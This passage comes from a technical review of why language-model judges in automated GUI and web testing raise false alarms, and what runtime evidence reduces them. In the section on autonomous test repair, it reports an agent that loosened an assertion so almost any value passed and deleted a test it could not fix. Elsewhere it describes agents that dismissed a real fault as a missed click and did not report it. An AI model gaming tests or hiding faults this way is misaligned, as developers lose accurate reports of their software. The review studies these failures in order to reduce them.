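4. The tool taps the item and waits three seconds. The fourth instance then compares the screenshots from before and after the tap, and answers that the step worked, that the scenario is complete or that the system misbehaved.

A screenshot and an element tree of the same screen each leave something out. The screenshot shows that text is pale, but not whether the program has disabled it. The tree can list whether it is disabled, but may not show that one window covers another.

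The last verdict also depends on every earlier step. If the first instance mistakes a closed menu for an open one, the tap lands on something else. The expected screen is then missing when the fourth instance checks for it, but only because the menu was never opened. Azevedo and colleagues name this as one way correct behaviour gets reported as a fault.

### What a greyed-out button means

A model can misinterpret an interface even when every action works and the screenshot is accurate. A semantic gap is the difference between the model's interpretation of an interface element and the element's actual meaning in that program.

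One false alarm from *RippleGUItester* concerned a "Commit" button that was enabled in the old version of an application and greyed out in the new one. The developers had changed the validation rules so that the button stays disabled until certain conditions hold. The model correctly detected the change but reported it as a fault, when the conditions had not yet been met. An element tree would not have corrected the verdict, because it would only have confirmed that the button was disabled; the model needed the rule that disables it.

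*LDMDroid* (Xiao, Huang and Wu, 2026) presents a tool that creates, edits, deletes, reads and searches for items in Android apps, then asks a model whether the app handled the data correctly. The paper attributes the tool's false reports mainly to semantic gaps. For example, when the tool opened a link's detail page in LinkHub, an app for saving links, the page didn't show the number "1" that had appeared with that link in the list. Nothing in the app was broken, but the model reported an inconsistency because it assumed that a detail page must repeat everything in the summary.

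Of the tool's 255 reports, 61.6% were correct. The model's own verdicts were probably less precise, because 11 of the 17 distinct bugs behind the reports were crashes, which the tool detects from the app's log.

Some misreadings come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the world. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explores mobile apps without a fixed test script. In the ESPN sports app, the tool tapped "UFC" and arrived at a section headed "MMA". The UFC stages mixed martial arts (MMA) fights, so this was the right section. The model first described the UFC news feed as loaded, then decided that UFC news was missing and reported a navigation fault.

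In the same session, the tool opened a video page and reported a fault because it had expected an article with text and images. Gao and colleagues count this as a false alarm too, but that is debatable because the page showed the message "Unable to Play Video", which a developer might well want to know about.

A model can also invent a rule for the whole application. In one case in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026), an agent completed an order in a web shop and noticed that the cart counter still showed 7. It wrote that the cart should be empty after a successful order, although the project's documentation states no such rule. The session ended with three false bug reports on a project without known faults. Most shops do empty the cart, so a human tester might have raised the same point.

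Semantic gaps can affect the test run as well as the verdict. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, the model wrote tests without looking at the live interface and guessed button labels from what such buttons are usually called, so some tests referred to elements that did not exist. Worse, a guessed identifier sometimes matched the wrong element, and the test continued without any error.

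### How RippleGUItester compares two versions

*RippleGUItester* gives the most detailed account of false alarms in this area. The tool looks for faults introduced by a code change. GPT-5.2 reads the change and its description and writes up to seven test scenarios. Using the new version of the application, Claude Opus 4.5 turns each scenario into clicks and keystrokes at particular screen coordinates. The tool then starts the old version in a fresh container and replays the same instructions.

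An ordinary image-processing program compares each pair of screenshots. It ignores slight differences in colour, joins neighbouring changed pixels into regions, and draws a numbered box around each region on both screenshots. GPT-5.2 receives the boxed screenshots, the box coordinates, the preceding action and the description of the change. It labels each difference as expected or as a bug. Finally, a model removes duplicate reports and reports that seem to come from half-drawn or randomly varying screens.

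The expectation therefore combines the old version, which shows how the application used to look, with the description of what was supposed to change. Any other difference is suspect. This rule works well when a change has side effects. One fix in Firefox concerned only the web address of the Passwords page, but afterward the page could open inside a small pop-up window instead of the main one. The description did not mention windows, so the model correctly reported a bug.

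The researchers ran the tool on 111 code changes in four desktop applications and labelled each report by hand.

| Application | Code changes | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (web browser) | 30 | 52 | 41 | 55.9% |
| Zettlr (writing) | 38 | 67 | 95 | 41.4% |
| JabRef (reference manager) | 18 | 19 | 21 | 47.5% |
| Godot (game engine) | 25 | 10 | 14 | 41.7% |
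| **Total** | **111** | **148** | **171** | **46.4%** |

The paper's text gives 111 as the number of correct reports, but 111 is the number of code changes. Only 148 correct reports would fit the stated precision.

Firefox's higher precision may be partly due to how the researchers chose the changes. They picked 30 that had each introduced at least one recorded bug, whereas only 12.2% of the 97,347 Firefox changes they examined had done so. The tool found 42 distinct bugs in these 30 changes, 13 of which were already recorded. Without those 13, there would be 29 distinct bugs and 41 false alarms, roughly the same proportion as in Zettlr and Godot. A team that runs such a tool on every change can expect precision closer to that in Zettlr and Godot.

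The tool missed 33 of the 46 recorded Firefox bugs that the researchers could check. They attribute 20 misses to scenarios that never included the necessary steps and 13 to scenarios that did not run properly. They attribute none to the judging model, so its errors in this study were almost entirely false alarms.

The count of correct reports is a little uncertain. The researchers found that 26 of the bugs still existed in the latest versions and reported them to the developers. The developers had fixed 16 and confirmed two, and six were still under discussion. They marked the remaining two as intended behaviour, so people who had examined the screens closely had also formed the wrong expectation.

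### Where the 171 false alarms came from

The researchers divide the false alarms into five classes.

**Rendering and timing (78).** In 39 cases, the difference came from when the tool took the screenshot. A blinking text cursor may appear in one screenshot and not in the other, a dialog may be only half drawn, or some content may arrive late. In the other 39, the application arranged its windows differently from one run to the next. Zettlr, for example, may open the same file in a different part of a split window.

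These alarms occurred despite two safeguards. The prompt told the model to ignore incomplete renderings, and the last pass was supposed to remove reports caused by timing or random layout. A single pair of pictures often doesn't contain enough information to do either. If a panel is missing from one picture, it may not have loaded yet, it may have moved, or the code change may have removed it.

Reasoning and hallucination accounted for 47 cases. In 38 of them, the model misread the marked screenshots or described something that was not in them. In six, it assumed the tool had performed an action when it had not. In the other three, it reported intended behaviour as a fault, such as the disabled "Rename" button in Zettlr.

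**Interaction and replay** accounted for 26 false alarms. Fifteen came from clicks and gestures that failed. In one case, the tool tried to resize a dialog by dragging its edge, but it specified only the starting point and relied on a default for the end. The dialog did not resize as planned, and the model reported a fault. The other 11 came from replaying coordinates in a version with a different layout. In one case, a code change had moved a password field. The click hit the field in the new version and a pop-up appeared, but the same click missed the field in the old version. The model reported the difference as a bug.

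**Intended changes (17).** The model correctly described a difference that the developers had meant to introduce, as with the "Commit" button.

**Other (3).** One was a real fault in both versions, which counts as a false alarm only because the tool checks whether the change broke something. The researchers could not classify the second without knowing more about the application. In the third, the application gave a PDF file a random name, and the replay looked for the name from the first run.

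The 78 rendering and timing alarms are faulty comparisons, but they can also be classified by what caused the faulty comparison. The table below does this, using a classification that is not the paper's own. It counts an unfinished picture as a wrong observation of the program, and the assumption that two runs will look alike as a wrong expectation.

| Cause | False alarms | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
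| Screenshot taken at the wrong moment | 39 | Observation |
| Layout that varies between runs | 39 | Expectation |
| Screen content misread or invented | 38 | Observation |
| Action assumed but not performed | 6 | Observation |
| Intended behaviour called a fault | 3 | Expectation |
| Click or gesture that failed | 15 | Run |
| Replay that missed its target | 11 | Run |
| Intended change called a fault | 17 | Expectation |
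| Other | 3 | Not assigned |

This gives 83 wrong observations, 59 wrong expectations and 26 invalid runs. Repeated runs would expose the 39 wrong expectations that concern unstable layouts, but not the 20 that depend on what the developers wanted.

Rendering, timing and replay account for 104 of the 171 false alarms, or 61%. The model's misreadings and assumptions account for 44, or 26%, and not all of those were inventions. Most of the tool's false alarms therefore came from how it ran the application and captured the screen. A model that read screenshots more accurately would probably make fewer of the 44 errors, but it would still miss content that had not yet appeared on screen.

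The 104 are still partly due to the model. It could have answered that the evidence was insufficient, although its task was to label each difference as either expected or a bug.

### Three false alarms step by step

The first case began with a harmless change. Developers moved the "Apply" button in a dialog called "Clean up entries".

1. The tool opened the dialog in both versions, and each drew its button correctly.
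2. The pixel comparison found a difference at the button's old position, where the old version had a button and the new version had empty background.
3. The tool drew a box around that position on both screenshots. On the new one, the box enclosed nothing.
4. The model took the empty outline for a button without a label and reported that the "Apply" button was blank or missing.

The model did see a rectangle in that place, because the tool had drawn one to direct attention to a difference. But the marker also changed the picture that the model had to judge. The paper suggests explaining the markers more clearly in the prompt. It does not report how many of the 38 misreadings came from markers and how many the model invented, like the extra edit icon.

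The second case concerned an input field. When a user clicks into a field, most programs show a focus indicator, such as a highlighted border or a cursor.

1. The tool did not perform any action that would put the focus on the field.
2. The screenshot showed the field without a focus indicator, which was correct.
3. The model assumed that the focusing action had taken place.
4. It expected an indicator, saw none and reported that the indicator was missing.

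The picture was accurate, and a focused field does need an indicator, but the model was wrong about what had happened before. The tool had included the instruction it executed at each step in the prompt, so the model already had the information it needed to reject this alarm.

The third case looks similar but has a different cause. The scenario was supposed to clear an address field by pressing Ctrl+A, which selects all the text, and then Backspace, which deletes it.

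1. The field never received the focus properly.
2. The tool sent both keystrokes, but they did not reach the field.
3. The screenshot showed the old address still in place.
4. The model reported that Ctrl+A and Backspace fail to clear the field.

A list of executed actions would not have helped here, because the tool did send the keystrokes. The missing fact was which element had focus when they arrived. A judge needs to know both whether the tool attempted an action and whether the action had its intended effect, and a screenshot may not show the effect.

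### Invention and missing information

These cases differ in how much a careful observer could have known. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, build this difference into their definition of hallucination for agents that operate graphical interfaces. They compare an agent with the best possible decision-maker that has the same information, and not with one that can see inside the program. An action *a* in an information state *s* is a hallucination if two conditions hold:

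- π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a\** | *s*)
- Q(*s*, *a\**) − Q(*s*, *a*) > δ

Here π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action, and *a\** is the best action for someone who knows only *s*. Q is the expected payoff from taking an action and then continuing as well as *s* allows, and δ is a tolerance for small losses. In words, the agent prefers a clearly worse action even though the information it has favours a better one. Nobody can compute *a\** for a real interface, so the researchers use the judgement of human experts who see only what the agent sees.

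The definition is about actions, but we can apply the same test to verdicts by asking whether a careful person with the same screenshots and notes would have reported the fault. Someone who knew about the numbered boxes would not have mistaken one for a blank button, and someone who checked the list of actions would not have reported a missing focus indicator, so both reports count as hallucinations. The address field report is different because someone who saw only the keystrokes and the unchanged text might well have made it too.

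Jin and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity perceptual aliasing, in which two different situations produce the same observation but require different responses. For example, a field that ignores Backspace looks the same as one that never received the keypress, and a page that will never load looks the same as one that needs three more seconds. A better model could express more doubt in these cases, but it could not reliably pick the right explanation.

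Their taxonomy, derived from the failures of existing agents, also divides what might simply be called "misreading the screen" into four kinds of perception error. An agent can misjudge the state of the whole screen, such as by reading a loading screen as a finished page; see an element that does not exist, like the invented edit icon; mistake an element's appearance or function, such as what a disabled button does; or confuse the relation between elements.

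The taxonomy lists reasoning errors separately. They include contradicting the recorded history, as with the focus indicator, and lacking outside knowledge, as with the UFC.

The same work tested how often three small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, could locate the right element on a screenshot. Before any extra training, they succeeded in 77–87% of cases on a benchmark of mobile, desktop and web screens, but in only 23–44% on a harder one that covers software such as development and design tools. The tools in this section mostly use larger models, so these rates do not carry over directly, but they suggest that clicks will miss more often, and so produce more invalid runs, in crowded desktop applications than on simple phone screens.

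### Whether other tools fail in the same way

Timing also caused false alarms in Gao and colleagues' mobile tool. In the property app Zillow, the tool tapped "Read more" to open an article and waited three seconds. The page was still loading, so the judging model allowed another attempt. The model that operates the app also recorded that the content had not loaded yet. After the second attempt the page was still blank, and the judging model reported that the link did not work. The researchers saw such reports for pages that took six or seven seconds to load. They point out that longer waits slow down testing and can hide faults that appear only briefly.

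*Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025) measures the false alarm rate directly, which is rarer. Professional testers wrote 62 test cases that pass on three websites, and the researchers altered some of them to produce 51 that fail. Each of the researchers' two agents then followed every test step by step and gave a verdict. The better agent reported a failure in 43% of the passing tests with GPT-4o, 44% with Gemini 2.0 Pro and 53% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over the three sites. The abstract's figure of up to 94% specificity is the share of failing tests that this agent caught, so it does not imply a false alarm rate of 6%.

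For 26 tests, the agent disagreed with the human tester whichever model it used. The researchers sorted these by cause:

- Six required something the agent could not do at all, such as opening a second browser tab.
- Six required a more delicate action than it performed. One form suggests place names as the user types. The agent entered "Rochester" all at once, no suggestion appeared, and the test could not continue.
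- Five involved something the agent did not see properly. Its screenshots came from the page's HTML, which does not include browser pop-ups, so a pop-up that was open on the screen was missing from the picture.
- Four were errors in checking a result, such as accepting a page as a grid when it was not.
- Five came from extra or premature steps that took the agent away from the test.

The first three causes concern what the agent can do and see, and they account for 17 of the 26 cases (65%). That is close to the 61% for rendering, timing and replay in *RippleGUItester*, but the two figures measure different things because the 26 cases include missed faults as well as false alarms. The 26 cases are also the tests that all three models failed, which favours causes the models share, such as a missing tool, over mistakes that only one model makes.

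In the car study, Azevedo and colleagues ran 30 scenarios on a physical test unit, and 28 reached a verdict. The tool found all five known faults but also reported eight of the 23 working functions as faulty, for a false alarm rate of 35% and a precision of 38.5%. They attribute the false alarms to the models' navigation errors and misread images, and to gestures the tool does not support, such as pressing and dragging.

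Those results include repeat runs by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, of every scenario that had ended in a fault or an error. Before those repeat runs, the false positive rate was 52.6%. It was 72.0% when a single model did the work of all four, because that model tended to report a fault when it had only failed to find the right screen. Repeating only the failures removes false alarms without rerunning every scenario, but it cannot recover a missed fault, because scenarios that pass are not repeated.

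Agents have trouble operating interfaces often enough to affect many verdicts. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) examined an agent that carries out tasks on websites and reports accessibility barriers. Of its 276 reports, 118 were false alarms, a precision of 57.2%. Of 516 task runs, 71.1% contained at least one failed action and 59.3% reached the step limit. The agent therefore often judged a site after something had gone wrong in its own run, though these figures don't establish that the failed actions caused the false alarms. The paper's own checker, which tests explicit properties on recorded interface states, reached a precision of 88.7%. Its remaining false alarms mostly involved imprecise properties and unrecorded details.

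The lowest precision comes from a benchmark in which the model also has to decide what to test. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the instructions an AI tool had used to build each of 100 web applications. Each model wrote its own checklist and tested the application against it. Precision ranged from 22.3% to 34.8%, with GPT-5.1 at 25.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 33.0%.

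The scoring makes false alarms more likely because several of a model's checks can correspond to one item on the human checklist, and a single failed check marks that item as defective. Even so, the results are consistent with the idea that a model raises more false alarms when it has to decide what the interface should do as well as operate it.

### When a model excuses a real fault

A click that has no effect can mean that the button is broken or that the click missed. The judge in *RippleGUItester* sometimes reported a fault in the application when its own tool had failed. Gao and colleagues found the opposite tendency in agents designed to complete tasks. In one app, a "Clear Completed" command did not remove the completed tasks. Agents tried the command again, looked for another route or treated the failure as a misplaced click, and did not report the fault. Such agents learn in training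 to get past obstacles, which is useful for completing a task but not for testing. The researchers' tool marks the position of each click on the screenshot so that the judging model can check whether the click hit the button.

Knowledge of timing problems can also mislead a model. In another case from *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, an agent tested a timer whose digits flip over as they change. It found about twice as many digits as the design called for, assumed the frame had been captured mid-flip, and passed the page, but the extra digits were a real fault. The same explanation would have been correct for many of the 39 badly timed screenshots in *RippleGUItester*, so telling a judge to be more tolerant of odd frames would prevent some false alarms but cause it to miss real faults. Reading the digits again after the flip had finished would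 have shown which explanation was right.

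## What runtime state to record and show the judge

Many of the false alarms in desktop and mobile apps began with a wrong guess about which actions had worked or whether the screen had finished changing. Records can replace such guesses, but the test tool has to collect these records during the run because most can't be reconstructed afterwards.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, present a tool that checks whether an AI agent completed a task on a phone or computer. It draws on three layers of state:

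- The trajectory is the history of the run: screenshots, actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down.
- The surface is what the interface shows now. A fresh screenshot or element tree captures it.
- Persisted state consists of files, databases and saved settings, which the interface may not show.

Sun and colleagues also separate "attested" evidence, which is an observation of the program's state, from "asserted" evidence, which only reflects what the agent intended or claimed. A file read after the run is attested, while the agent's closing message is asserted. A screenshot taken just before a click is also only asserted evidence of what the click did. Asserted evidence can help decide where to look, but it can't establish that a requirement holds. Ordinary tests need the same distinction, because a line in a test script that clicks "Save" doesn't prove that the program saved anything.

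### Recording a run step by step

The order of these steps matters. A perfect database query reveals nothing about a "Save" button that the tool never managed to click.

1. Confirm that each planned action took effect. Keep the action, its target and a screenshot from afterwards. Some recordings pair each action with the screen before it, so only the next frame can show the effect, a point that the review prompt in *Trace2World* (2026) makes explicit. It also helps to have the model describe what changed before it decides whether the action worked. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a desktop agent's success rate fell by 6.7% without this separate description. A model that knows the intended action may describe the expected result instead of the actual screen, so it is safer to leave the intention out at this stage.

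2. Wait for the state to settle, and capture it more than once. A fixed pause is too short for some pages and wastes time on others. Waiting until a page stops making network requests is also unreliable, because some pages never stop. A better signal is something specific to the test, such as the heading of the requested article, with a generous time limit. If two captures then differ, the screen is still changing or varies by itself, and the judge shouldn't treat either capture as final.

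3. Read properties directly where possible. A tool can query whether a button is enabled, which field has the focus, what value a field holds and which response code a server returned. Ordinary code can compare these values with the expected ones, so the model doesn't have to interpret pixels. *WebTestPilot* (2026) restricts the model to assertions about elements extracted from recorded page states, which leaves less room for inconsistent verdicts. Some reads disturb the program, so their order matters too. Sun and colleagues' tool reads the clipboard last because doing so changes the screen.

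4. Record the state before and after. In one Android task, an agent had to record one video but recorded three. Two other judges accepted the run, but Sun and colleagues' tool found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. A snapshot from before the run also prevents the opposite mistake, in which old videos make a correct run look wrong. Some faults need less. Overlapping text is visible in a single capture, while a button that does nothing shows up only in a comparison of the states on both sides of the click. *GUITestScape* (2026) therefore uses separate verifiers for display faults and interaction faults.

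5. Require the verdict to cite the record that supports it. A developer can then open the exact file, frame or log line. A program can also reject a verdict that cites nothing. Sun and colleagues' tool discards any finding whose citation doesn't match a check that it ran.

6. Allow "cannot tell". Sun and colleagues' tool marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and needs two separate pieces of evidence before it marks one as unmet. On a set of difficult Android runs, they combined several passes under these rules and got two wrong failure verdicts. A majority vote that counted abstentions as failures produced at least 20.

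When the judge answers "cannot tell", it is often worth checking again before involving a person. An unrelated tool with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (2026), learned to make such checks through the interface. Its evaluation includes 33 desktop tasks where the recording omitted the state needed to decide, but a further check could still find it.

### What each kind of record can show

The accessibility tree in the table is an element tree that browsers and operating systems provide mainly for screen readers.

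| Record | What it proves | What it misses | A false alarm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What was visible at one moment, including colour and overlap | Other moments, hidden properties, saved data | A report of overlapping text based only on layout coordinates |
| Element or accessibility tree | Labels, values, and whether an element is enabled or has the focus | How the screen looks, and anything drawn as a picture | A report of a blank button, when the judge mistook a marker for a button |
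| Program output and exceptions | The returned value, or the error that stopped the program | Errors that the program caught and hid | A claim that `isLeapYear(1900)` returns `true` |
| Logs | Which actions the tool sent and which events the program recorded | Events that developers didn't log, and often whether an action reached its target | A report of a missing focus indicator, when no action had focused the field |
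| Network traffic | Which requests the program sent, and what the server answered and when | What the program did with the answer | A report of a dead link, when the answer is still on its way |
| Stored data | What the program saved | Unsaved changes, and what the user sees | A report of lost data, when the program saved it but the screen doesn't show it |

Stored data prevented a false alarm in another Android task, where an agent had to put songs into a playback queue in a given order. The queue in the app's database was correct, but two judges that didn't use Sun and colleagues' method marked the run as failed. One saw only the final screenshot. The other was a script with full device access, but the model that wrote it had not first inspected how the app stores its data. A judge with access to stored data therefore also needs to know where to find the relevant records.

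### When structured state misleads

Structured records describe what the program declares, which may differ from what it draws. For example, a slide's title and subtitle can have frames that don't overlap, while the text spills out of one frame and covers the other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) prompts its judge to answer layout questions by measuring the position of each word in the finished PDF, rather than relying on the frames alone.

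Stored files can mislead in the same way. Sun and colleagues describe a desktop task in which the agent exported a finished file and every other judge accepted the run. A check that the exported file exists would pass, but a preview frame showed the text at the top of the picture, and the task required it in the centre.

Conversely, a screenshot can lack information that the accessibility tree contains. In a shopping task, the final screenshot showed cheap shoes, but the accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search, not the required category page, and listed prices above the limit.

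A structured record may also be incomplete. Long accessibility trees often don't fit in a prompt, so tools cut them off. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes an instruction to look for a truncation warning and assume nothing about the missing part. Without such a warning, a judge may report that a button is missing when it was in the part of the tree that was cut.

A claim that something is missing depends on how widely the judge searched. Sanayei and colleagues let the judge claim that an agent never called a particular tool only after it has checked every recorded call, and a search with no matches doesn't count. Sun and colleagues treat a failed file search as weak evidence, and in their prompt they prefer listing the whole folder to checking for one exact file name.

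### One alarm, three records

Suppose a test renames `draft.md` to `report.md` in a writing application, and a judge reports that the file still has its old name.

If the judge has only a screenshot with `draft.md` in the sidebar, it can tell only that this text was visible at that moment. The rename may have failed, but the tool may also have missed the menu, the sidebar may not have refreshed yet, or the sidebar may show the document's title instead of its file name.

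The action log shows that the tool opened the rename field, typed `report.md` and pressed Enter. If Enter were missing from the log, the run would be invalid and the alarm would not be evidence of a bug. If the log also shows that the field had focus and closed afterwards, the tool probably entered the new name correctly. But the log doesn't show whether the rename failed or the sidebar is outdated. It may even make a false alarm more convincing, because it rules out a mistake by the tool without testing the other innocent explanations.

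The tool can check the file system to determine whether the rename happened, if it also listed the folder before the test. Otherwise, a `report.md` from an earlier run could be mistaken for the renamed file.

| Folder after the test | What follows |
|---|---|
| `report.md` with the old content, no `draft.md` | The rename worked, so the alarm is false |
| `draft.md` only | The rename failed, provided the command reached the program |
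| Both files | The program made a copy, which is a different fault from the one reported |
| Neither file | The program may have moved the file, so the search should continue elsewhere |

In the first case, the sidebar still shows the wrong name. If it still does in a later capture, the judge may have found a real display fault, but it should report that fault and not a failed rename. Whether the sidebar has to update immediately depends on what the developers intended, which the file system doesn't record.

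### Tests written without looking at the page

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* shows what can happen when a model has access to runtime state but doesn't use it. The system in this case study chose features of an enterprise web application to test, wrote and ran the tests, and tried to repair the ones that failed. It produced 300 reports over 126 days.

One model call wrote each test from a summary of the scenario and lists of existing page components, without tools to inspect the live page. A separate agent could check selectors, the expressions that identify elements on a page, but it ran only after a test had failed. The study found six distinct invented selectors and function calls, which appeared in 36 reports. These were 12% of all reports and about 19% of the 187 that had an executable test.

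The study recommends checking every selector against the live page before the test runs. If a selector matches nothing, the tool marks the test as invalid, so nobody mistakes the resulting timeout for a fault in the application. This check wouldn't catch a guessed selector that matches the wrong element, so the tool should also record the label and role of each matched element.

Navigation timeouts were more common than invented selectors, appearing in 120 reports. Closed browser windows appeared in 48, and a report could contain several kinds of failure. Because of these failures, the system also needs a record of the environment, so that it can set aside a broken run before it tries to repair the test.

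The repair agent received runtime evidence, including a snapshot of the page after each failure, but its goal was to make the test pass. In one case, it replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. The snapshot could help the agent find the right element, but the agent couldn't learn from it that the value had to be 5. In another case, the agent deleted a test it couldn't fix. Seven of the ten groups of tests eventually passed, but only five without such changes.

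The study covers one system, and one person classified the failures. It also has no comparison run in which the system checked selectors first, so it can't show how many failures that check would have prevented.

### Verdicts tied to evidence

*GUISpector* (Kolthoff, Kretzer and colleagues, 2025) follows much of the procedure above using only what a user can see. A model receives a requirement, its acceptance criteria (the individual conditions that must hold) and a screenshot of a web application. The model chooses an action, the tool performs it and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the model judges each criterion separately and must give concrete evidence for each verdict. The tool cleans up the environment before and after every run so data from one test can't affect the next.

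*From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, a dissertation by Kolthoff (2026), includes an example from a recipe application. Users should be able to mark an ingredient "Use Soon", see it highlighted and find the mark still there later. The model added an apple, clicked the button and checked the highlight, then reloaded the page and confirmed that the mark was still there. Reloading is a useful substitute when a tester can't read the database, because a fresh page has to get the value from storage.

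Kolthoff and colleagues tested the tool on 450 acceptance criteria for five small web applications and compared its verdicts with human labels. It reported about 5% of the satisfied criteria as violated and missed about 15% of the real violations. Of the violations it reported, 90% were real. Each requirement took an average of 24 steps and more than five minutes, and cost $0.67.

This false alarm rate is far below the 43–53% that Chevrot and colleagues measured for web-testing agents, but it comes from much simpler applications. A coding model wrote each one as a single file that stored its data locally, so there were few slow pages or server errors. The experiment also didn't test the tool without the evidence requirement, so it doesn't show how much that requirement helped.

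In GUISpector, the same model gathers the evidence and decides what it means. Sanayei and colleagues separate these tasks in SAURON, a tool that judges the work of AI agents. Its investigator submits each claim with a pointer to the source, such as the path of a stored value. Ordinary code checks simple, exact claims, for example by comparing a claimed savings goal of $20,000 with the stored value. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited source. The final verdict can rest only on claims that passed these checks, and the tool saves those claims as a receipt.

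Switching off the claim checks lowered SAURON's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93 and its cost by 40%. Switching off only the separate model call, which checks interpretations, lowered F1 by the same amount, so the benefit came from that check. The F1 score doesn't show whether false alarms or missed faults increased.

### Giving the same judge more or less evidence

To measure how much recorded runtime state helps a judge, an experiment can give the same judge more or less of it and count both false alarms and missed failures. Comparing two tools can't show this, because they usually differ in other ways too. Few experiments have tested a single judge this way, and the three below all concern judges of AI agents, not ordinary software tests.

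Sanayei and colleagues report the largest effect. They turned recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent into 637 pairs, each with one faulty and one sound version. Two existing judges, Autorubric and Gandalf, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluated the pairs with and without the trace, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

| Judge | Evidence | False alarm rate | Missed-fault rate |
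|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's final answer | 68% | 49% |
| Autorubric | Final answer and trace | 13% | 16% |
| Gandalf | Final answer and stored state | 43% | 48% |
| Gandalf | Final answer, stored state and trace | 7% | 26% |

Both error rates fell for both judges, so the trace didn't simply make them more lenient. But the size of the improvement is partly due to how the test was designed. Many of the faults were visible only in the trace, so a judge without it could answer correctly only by luck, and abstentions counted as errors.

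The trace alone was not enough when the judge had to check stored data. In one group of pairs, the fault was a stored value that no longer matched what the agent had reported. Autorubric received the trace but not the stored value, and it misjudged at least 94% of the sound runs in this group. Gandalf received both but still flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. SAURON, which is instructed to compare the trace with the stored state, did far better on this group. Across all pairs, it had a false alarm rate of 2% and missed 3% of the faults.

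Sun and colleagues tested a judge on 74 Android tasks, letting it inspect either the interface alone or the interface plus files and databases. Adding the files and databases cut the false alarm rate from 42% to 12%, counting abstentions as failures, as the paper does. The judge accepted 3 of the 41 failed tasks in each condition.

The published percentages imply that, with the interface alone, the judge wrongly reported one completed task as a failure and abstained on 13 others, and that with stored data it reported none as failures and abstained on four. The main benefit was that the judge could reach a verdict more often, since there was only one false alarm to remove. Stored data would probably prevent more false alarms for a team whose judge must answer pass or fail.

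In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a GPT-4o mini judge read an agent's account of its work on a website, with or without the final screenshot and accessibility tree. The paper reports precision and recall for successful runs, which are enough to calculate both kinds of error. The last column divides by the number of successful runs, so its values can be compared between rows but are not missed-fault rates.

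| Evidence about the final page | False alarm rate | Failed runs accepted per 100 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 48 |
| Screenshot | 21.7% | 43 |
| Accessibility tree | 13.9% | 54 |
| Both | 18.3% | 50 |

Only the screenshot reduced both false alarms and the number of failed runs the judge accepted. The accessibility tree prevented the most false alarms, but it also led the judge to accept more failed runs. With both records, the judge did worse on each measure than with whichever single record was better on that measure. The judge was a small model from 2024, and newer models may handle combined evidence better.

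Newer models may not need the whole trace at once either. SAURON normally retrieves short passages from the trace as it needs them. When Sanayei and colleagues put the whole trace into the prompt instead, SAURON's F1 score rose by only 0.01 and its cost tripled. When they removed access to the trace entirely, the score fell by 0.15. Giving the judge access to the right record therefore seems more important than showing it every record in full.

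When the judge had good access to evidence, most of the remaining errors were about what the criterion required. On another set of 2,586 human-labeled criteria, SAURON disagreed with the labels 65 times. According to Sanayei and colleagues, all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not about what the evidence showed. In 48 of them, SAURON read the criterion more strictly than the annotators and reported a problem where they saw none. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", and SAURON rejected it because the year was missing. More runtime evidence would not have helped, because SAURON and the annotators agreed on what the report contained.

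## Checking a reported failure by running the program

Once a judge has reported a failure, a developer can test the report. Most failure reports claim that a particular input makes the program behave in a particular way, and running the program on that input often shows within seconds whether the claim is true.

### What a checkable alarm contains

To check an alarm by running the program, a developer needs an input or a series of steps, the result the judge expects and the result the judge says the program gives. A complaint such as "the century logic looks incomplete" provides none of these. Bug reports written by people often omit them too. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2021), in *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?*, cite earlier work in which about 65% of bug reports did not state the correct behaviour and 49% gave no steps. Jin and Chen recommend making the model supply a concrete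 counterexample and cite the exact clause of the requirement that the code violates.

Suppose a judge claims that `nextLeapYear(1896)` returns 1900 when it should return 1904. One call has three possible outcomes.

| Result of the run | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1904, as expected | The run refutes the alarm for this input |
| 1900, as claimed | The symptom is real, and it is a fault if the expectation is right |
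| Anything else, such as a crash | The judge was wrong about what the program does, but there may be a different fault |

Reproducing a symptom confirms the observation but doesn't test whether the expectation was correct. One Firefox user reported that a muted video played automatically. Anyone could have reproduced that, but a developer replied that muted videos were supposed to autoplay. A run can therefore verify every part of a checkable alarm except the clause it cites for the expected behavior.

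### Testing the judge's own fix

A developer can ask a judge that rejects code to correct it too, and then has a second program to run. Jin and Chen use the corrected program in their Fix-guided Verification Filter. They added the filter to the prompt that had made models reject so much correct code, which asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

1. The judge reads the requirement and the code. The filter acts only if the judge rejects the code and supplies a fix.
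2. The filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's reference tests.
3. It also runs both on extra tests, which GPT-4o writes from the specification and its examples.
4. It compares the results and keeps or overturns the rejection.

| Original | Fix | Likely meaning | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests demand too much, or the fix is wrong | Fall back to the reference tests and ask the judge again, at most twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |
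| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Reject |

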